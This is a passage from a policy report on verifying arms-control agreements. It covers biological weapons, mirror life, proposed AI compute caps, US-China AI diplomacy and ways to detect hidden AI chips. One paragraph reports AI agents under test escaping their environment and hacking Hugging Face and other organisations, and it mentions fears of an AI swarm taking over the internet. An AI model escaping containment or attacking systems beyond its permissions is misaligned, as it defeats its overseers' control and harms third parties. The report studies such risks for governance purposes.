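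The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union opposed them and partly because Western governments thought they could do without them. President Richard Nixon had given up the American biological arsenal in 1969, before the treaty existed, after advisers told him that the weapons were unreliable and that the United States did not need them. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987 the parties have also had an agreement to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many submit no reports and nobody checks the rest.

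### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which secretly worked on weapons while appearing to develop medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its height in the 1980s. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was designed to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax if war came.

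In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but several prominent Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

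People who had worked in the programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They saw far more equipment than the stated work seemed to need, but their hosts evaded questions and insisted that everything was for defence. The visitors left convinced that there was a weapons programme but could not prove it. In 1992 Alibek emigrated to the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years, before foreign experts had seen its main military laboratories.

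Soviet officials had justified the programme partly by claiming that the Americans must be cheating too. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to American sites, and he later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no such weapons. Inspections might therefore have removed one motive for the programme as well as exposing it, though no one can know whether Soviet leaders would have believed what they saw.

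### Why germs are harder to check than chemicals

A chemical arsenal has to be large to matter in a war, so it requires tonnes of ingredients, which leave purchase records, and plants built to handle them. Nuclear accounting likewise relies on the fact that 25 kilograms of uranium stays 25 kilograms, but living organisms multiply. A single bacterium that divides once an hour would, with enough food, have almost 17 million descendants after a day (2²⁴). Inspectors would therefore learn little from comparing what a laboratory received with what it used and shipped, and they could not ignore even a tiny amount of a dangerous germ.

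The equipment is also small and ordinary. Vaccine makers, breweries and hospitals all grow microorganisms, and none of this work needs anything as recognizable as the long rows of centrifuges at a uranium plant. Biology scores badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, since military work looks like civilian work and civilian work is everywhere. Even an inspector who finds a dangerous pathogen in a freezer learns little, because a laboratory developing a vaccine needs the same pathogen. The difference may lie in the purpose of the work, which the inspector can't determine by testing a sample.

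Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation at a biological laboratory. A chemical plant that has made a forbidden product often retains traces of it, and converting the plant can take months, whereas a biological laboratory could return to permitted work much faster. In the earlier arithmetic, this corresponds to a short breakout time and a low monthly chance of detection.

Inspectors can still sometimes find a biological programme if they have enough access. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. Getting to that point took the inspectors four years, even with powers that the victors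 had imposed on a defeated country.

### The failed protocol of 2001

After the revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq, the parties began in 1995 to negotiate a protocol that would add verification to the biological treaty. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of the declared facilities at random, asked for clarification where a declaration seemed wrong, and investigated suspected violations on request.

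The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, who could work at sites they did not have to declare, and would expose the secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies. The pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against random visits, because a visitor might learn about a valuable strain or production method. In September the *New York Times* revealed that the American government had been running secret biodefence projects and, in one of them, had copied a Soviet germ bomb to study it. The government considered this work legal, though foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

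European governments and many others wanted the protocol. They conceded that it would miss some violations, but thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give states that suspected a violation a way to raise questions. Other countries also had objections. Iran, China and several developing countries wanted the protocol to limit the export controls that Western states imposed on biological equipment, and Russia wanted precise lists and quantities, which others feared would create loopholes. The American refusal ended the talks, but the other countries might not have agreed even without it. In December 2001 the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group.

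### Can a weak inspection do harm?

The American objection amounts to a claim that false assurance is worse than none. Suppose that a government thinks there is a chance a that a rival has a secret programme, and that inspections would find such a programme with probability q and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is cheating is

a(1 − q)/(1 − aq).

If a is 10 per cent, a clean report lowers the suspicion as follows.

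| Chance that inspectors find a programme | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

A clean report from weak inspectors is only slight evidence that a country is complying. It does harm if a government treats it as proof and then cuts spending on vaccines, disease surveillance or intelligence. A country that is cheating can also cite the report in its defence.

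Even a weak inspection can deter cheating. If the chance of being caught is 30 per cent, a government can expect to lose by cheating when being caught would harm it more than about 2.3 times as much as succeeding would benefit it. Inspections can also help an innocent state answer an accusation. In 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine and the United States were running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. A special meeting of the treaty's parties reached no conclusion, and the Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation. There were no trusted inspectors to send, so governments mostly went on believing the side they had believed before.

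False assurance comes from how governments read inspection results, so stating plainly what an inspection could have missed can reduce the danger. The OPCW did this in Syria when it refused for years to call the country's declaration complete. A modest system of declarations and investigations therefore seems better than none, provided that states keep up their other defences, but it would not bring the chance of detection near the level that single-actor risk requires. The Biological Weapons Convention has also done better without inspectors than many people expected. Biological weapons have not become widespread, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports from the current talks, credits the convention with a major part in this.

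### The talks in late 2026

In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus. At the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, but any of them can withdraw that agreement until they adopt the whole text. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all the parties will consider the result in 2027.

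Even if countries adopted all the current proposals, inspections would not begin soon. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed enlarging the Geneva office from four people to seven and creating another working group, which would develop ways to verify compliance and report to the conference due in 2032. In August the chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, suggested that the 2027 conference might put some decisions into effect immediately rather than wait until 2032.

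Delegates still disagree about export controls, sanctions and whether verification could be legally binding. The United States questioned the phrase "legally binding" in August, but Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse if the group fails in December.

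The American position had seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a longtime observer of the talks, found no plan behind the announcement. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, where they suggested using AI to help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned verification only briefly and did not connect it with AI. When the working group met in August 2026, the only new working paper was from Iran and concerned attacks on biological facilities.

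AI might help analysts compare publications, purchases and declarations, but it would not give them access to a laboratory and could not show why a scientist had ordered a particular germ.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

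In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed them to be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and might not detect a mirror germ. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, some of the scientists had once hoped to build such an organism, but changed their minds after studying the danger. They thought it was at least a decade away. They could be wrong about how well it would survive, since it could digest fewer of the nutrients it found, but nobody can safely test this by making one.

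Mirror life is close to a pure case of single-actor risk. One laboratory could cause the harm by accident, and restraint by other countries would not reduce it. Unlike in the AI race, the first to succeed would gain little and would be among the victims, so a government that believes the scientists' warning has good reason to hold back whatever others do. The most likely offender is someone who does not believe the warning. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a RAND report from July 2026, lists as possible offenders people who reject the scientists' concerns or think they can control the organism, as well as those who might want a weapon.

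States have made no binding agreement on mirror life since the warning. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs only if they have no peaceful purpose, so it probably does not forbid a laboratory from making a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) found that governments had not yet set out policies on the subject. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* has since reported that American government documents on dangerous research mention mirror organisms.

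Verification may be easier for mirror bacteria than for natural pathogens, as long as no mirror bacterium exists. A laboratory can grow a natural pathogen from a tiny sample, but there is no mirror bacterium to sample. Building the first one would require mirror-image components that chemists have to make, so suppliers could check who orders them and in what amounts, much as the chemical convention tracks ingredients. Those who screen DNA orders usually look for sequences from known pathogens, and would also have to check the handedness of the molecules. Funders and journals could watch for work on the larger mirror structures that a living cell would need.

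Such checks require agreement on the line between useful chemistry and dangerous biology, but RAND Europe's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. The checks would also work only before a mirror bacterium is made, because it could then reproduce, and anyone with a sample would no longer need the suppliers.

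## What limits on AI have been proposed and accepted?

A laboratory that made the first mirror bacterium would gain little from it, but the first company or state to build a far more capable AI system might gain a great deal. Governments also disagree about whether such a system would endanger everyone. Researchers have drafted treaties that would ban the largest AI training runs. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to talk, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions.

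### Why one developer might be enough

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system does well at its tasks. Nobody can read a system's goals from its weights or edit the weights to improve those goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence made this way might permanently disempower humanity, whoever built it. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task.

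The other danger is misuse. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, fears that a lone individual or a doomsday cult could use AI to design a virus that kills most people. The single actor would then be a user, and the developer's failure would be making the system available.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). The incidents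 show that AI agents can get past the barriers around them, but not that an escaped system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

Some officials reject the idea of limiting AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but set out the sceptics' argument that AI improves gradually and still fails at simple tasks, so people will have to supervise it for a long time. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument, because the agents did serious damage without supervision.

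Whether one actor could harm everyone with AI depends largely on how well others can defend themselves. If they could contain an escaped system or stop an AI-designed virus, one developer's mistake would be a bad accident rather than a worldwide catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, probably including biological ones, are much cheaper than any defence. Attackers may also get better tools first, even where defenders would eventually win.

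### Limits on computing power

Most draft treaties limit the computing used to train a model, because training a very capable one takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could count chips and operations before a model exists, but could test it for dangerous abilities only afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls such a limit a "Compute Pause Button". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with the proposal by Scher and colleagues and with two others from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

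The last column of the table gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would reach the banned amount in 100 days running at half their top speed.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses training above | How it would work | H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² | The United States and China lead a worldwide coalition; outsiders get no AI chips | About 230 |
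| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | A worldwide regime limits the production and export of chips | About 2,300 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Developers and computing providers need licences | About 230,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Developers need licences | About 230,000 |

The strictest ban thus begins at a thousandth of the computing that the loosest would allow. It would rule out training a new model with as much computing as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, though people could keep using the existing one. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a licensed developer could use 250 times as much computing as DeepSeek-R1 did.

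Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. This kind of uncertainty often ruined cooperation in the laboratory experiments. A treaty can set a clear legal limit even when the danger point is unknown, so that states at least agree on what counts as cheating, but it cannot guarantee that the limit is safe.

The draft treaties also restrict groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half speed, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so secretly breaching the ban on a single small cluster would be very slow. They would pass the 10²² monitoring threshold in 15 days. Miotti and colleagues, like the campaign group ControlAI, would set the threshold for a licence at 10¹⁷ operations a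 second, roughly 100 H100s. Aguirre's threshold is ten times higher.

A fixed compute limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. States would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller and smaller sites unless they also banned research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues propose such a ban, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

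Earlier proposals were at least as varied. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ operations, while *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) lists plans to regulate training at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Existing laws use such thresholds to impose duties rather than bans. In the European Union, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk".

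The drafts also differ in how long a halt would last. Scher and colleagues want one that could last decades, until researchers can show that they know how to control a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause for a couple of years. In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Albergotti compares the sudden statesmanship this would take to a fairy tale. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with steps that build confidence. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described all such international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

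### Warnings without a cap

States could also promise to warn each other of accidents without limiting what anyone builds. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected China and the United States to share methods of testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents. This is much easier to accept than a cap, because neither side gives up its competitive position. A timely warning might help the other side contain an escaped system or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

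Such a promise relies on the country where the accident happens, which may not notice in time or may keep quiet, as Chinese officials did early in the SARS outbreak, to protect its reputation or its lead. A warning also comes after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious failure is catastrophic.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research. Their letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, did not call for using those tools yet. Having them ready would shorten the delay if governments later decided that they needed a slowdown, but governments would still have to agree on one.

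### What governments and companies accepted in 2026

On 21 September, during the United Nations General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a "capability threshold".

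The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and neither did India, Japan or South Korea. The Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and includes no request to slow down. Few of the states that could build the most dangerous systems have signed it, and under the weakest-link rule, support from other states cannot make up for those that have not.

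Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026) contrasts this with the nuclear hotline of 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In mid-November the channel was still not working (VOA, 2026).

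The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, 2026). The two governments had made a similar promise in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not define them. A promise about how armies use AI does not limit how capable AI becomes, and other states would struggle to check whether a human or an AI had made a decision inside a command centre.

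Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump called "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator notes that the companies say they believe each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

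None of these agreements limits AI development or gives anyone the right to verify what another party is doing.

### Why Washington and Beijing will not slow down

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is that the United States is ahead. After the September summit, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at one to two years (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei usually estimates the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States alone paused for longer than its lead, it would fall behind. An equal cap could also erase the lead, because China could keep advancing until it reached the limit while the United States waited there. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty.

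Beijing objects that a slowdown would keep China behind. When Amodei called for one in September, the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei had written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while slowing down. Xi has said that AI must remain under human control, but he has accepted no limit on Chinese development.

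McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States must put pressure on China before the two can cooperate. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, doubts that China would accept or keep real limits while it hopes to catch up. At the two governments' AI talks in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. McGuire proposes closing the loopholes in those controls, which might extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. If China were falling further behind and feared what American AI could do, it might welcome limits on both sides. It would also have more reason to fear that the United States would catch and punish cheating.

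The argument explains why China might come to want an agreement, but not why the United States would still want one. Trump has said that a country in the lead does not "open it up", so a longer lead might make Washington less willing to accept limits. Pressure could also persuade Beijing that the real aim is to keep China weak. But a longer lead would let American companies slow down for a while without being overtaken, which is why Amodei wants that lead. The events of November do little to settle this. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still took part but gave up very little.

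### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. No incident prompted the decision, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

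Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But one company's delay does little to postpone a dangerous capability if a rival is close behind.

Suppose one company would reach such a capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 11 June. If the first company waits six weeks, the capability arrives only ten days later, on 11 June. The delay may still be useful in other ways, for example by giving the company time to improve its security. Better security makes a model harder to steal, and a theft would let more actors misuse it.

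Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay of pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original starting date, and that it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors would have carried legal risk. But the company released other new models on 9 November.

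OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Outside testers then told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but it released the model anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's own rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

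## Could hidden AI chips be found?

The companies that delayed training in 2026 announced it themselves. A company or state breaking an agreement would keep quiet, so inspectors would have to look for something it would need. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisory board, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that anyone with enough chips to break an agreement must be under monitoring. Inspectors would therefore have to

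- keep new chips under watch from the factory onwards
- find existing chips that nobody has declared
- make sure that nobody misuses the chips they are watching.

Watching declared chips is worth little if enough others are hidden, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

### Why new chips can be counted

Very few companies are involved in making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors. An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that mounts the processor and memory together in one unit, and no rival can yet match its volume and quality.

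Inspectors at these few plants could record every chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would also ban sending chips or chip-making machines outside the monitored system, and would close any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They expect this to work today, because governments could halt all production as a last resort. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium. If 10,000 chips leave a plant and only 9,990 arrive, the missing ten cannot be explained as measurement error.

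At present, a factory for the most advanced chips would be too large and complicated to build in secret. A secret factory would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous system. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner, because they would be smaller than the factories. The plan also depends on China, which makes some AI chips of its own, agreeing to let inspectors into its factories.

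### The chips that reached China

The nearest thing to a test of chip controls is the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022 and which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s. That was about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. If all these chips worked together at half speed, they would pass the threshold of even the loosest proposed ban, 10²⁷ operations, in about five weeks, but they are spread among many buyers.

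Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first started with court cases and press reports about chip smuggling, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

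The combined estimate has a wide 90 per cent range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of using papers for Malaysia and Singapore to send China more than $300 million of servers.

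These losses are only limited evidence of what would happen under a treaty. The United States did not track each chip after it was sold, the office that enforces the controls is understaffed, and dealers in China break no Chinese law by selling the chips. If China joined an agreement, its police could pursue the dealers. But a government that wanted to cheat could protect them, so inspectors would need to check where chips are long after they leave the factory.

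### Checking a chip's location

One way to do this is to time a signal. A trusted computer at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a coded proof of its identity, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that takes t seconds in all comes from a chip no more than

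100,000 × t kilometres away.

If a chip replies to a computer within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that computer. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip moved there from Malaysia would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Kuala Lumpur. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

The method relies on a secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. If someone copied the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent such tampering. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and those chips would pass the check because they are where they should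 be.

A US House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The act would require location checks, but it was one of several bills still pending in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own checking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, but that is a small fraction of the millions in use.

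### Tracing the chips that already exist

If no new chips could escape monitoring, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Much of that work would consist of checking records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures seem to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the total. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the records of a few companies would cover most of it.

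Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection.

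The upper limit is uncertain because Epoch AI's count relies on sales figures and company disclosures and does not explicitly model smuggled chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked for just the largest sites. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare the rest, and inspectors could compare their declarations with sales records. Scher and colleagues point out that even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

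### What a search can see

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment. That equipment is the best sign of a data centre that is visible from above, but it is less distinctive at smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling | What it looks like | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
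| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | A fairly small building with far too much cooling | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | A 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would stand out. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 100 chips would be less conspicuous, because it could be cooled by packaged air conditioners of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

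Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. In its test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and none drew between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If a search covered a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 sites.

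Infrared images could shorten the list of possible sites, because a busy data centre stays at about the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other data centres, so someone would still have to visit the sites.

Whether the small sites matter depends on the treaty's limit. The next table shows how long a site would take to reach each amount of computing if its chips ran at half speed.

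| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 230 days |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years | 63 years |
| 100 | 230 days | 6 years | 63 years | 630 years |

Satellites could be the main means of enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because a site just too small for them to detect reliably would need more than six years to exceed it. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴, which a container of chips could exceed in less than eight months. This lower limit leaves a wider safety margin but is harder to enforce by searching.

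A cheater could also split training among many small sites, but this currently works poorly. The largest successful training run of this kind reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public information, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that they did not examine what intelligence agencies can do. They also considered only technical obstacles, and a search might fail because a government refused to let inspectors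 in, even if the site were technically detectable.

### Power records, insiders and intelligence

Electricity records could also help inspectors find hidden AI chips, because the chips usually run around the clock, while most businesses use much less power at night. Steady use would not prove that a site has AI chips, since smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would need the power companies' cooperation, and the companies' records would not include a site that generated its own electricity.

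Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images. If a satellite search has a 60 per cent chance of finding a site and power records independently have a 50 per cent chance, together they have an 80 per cent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). The gain is smaller if the site's builders planned to evade both.

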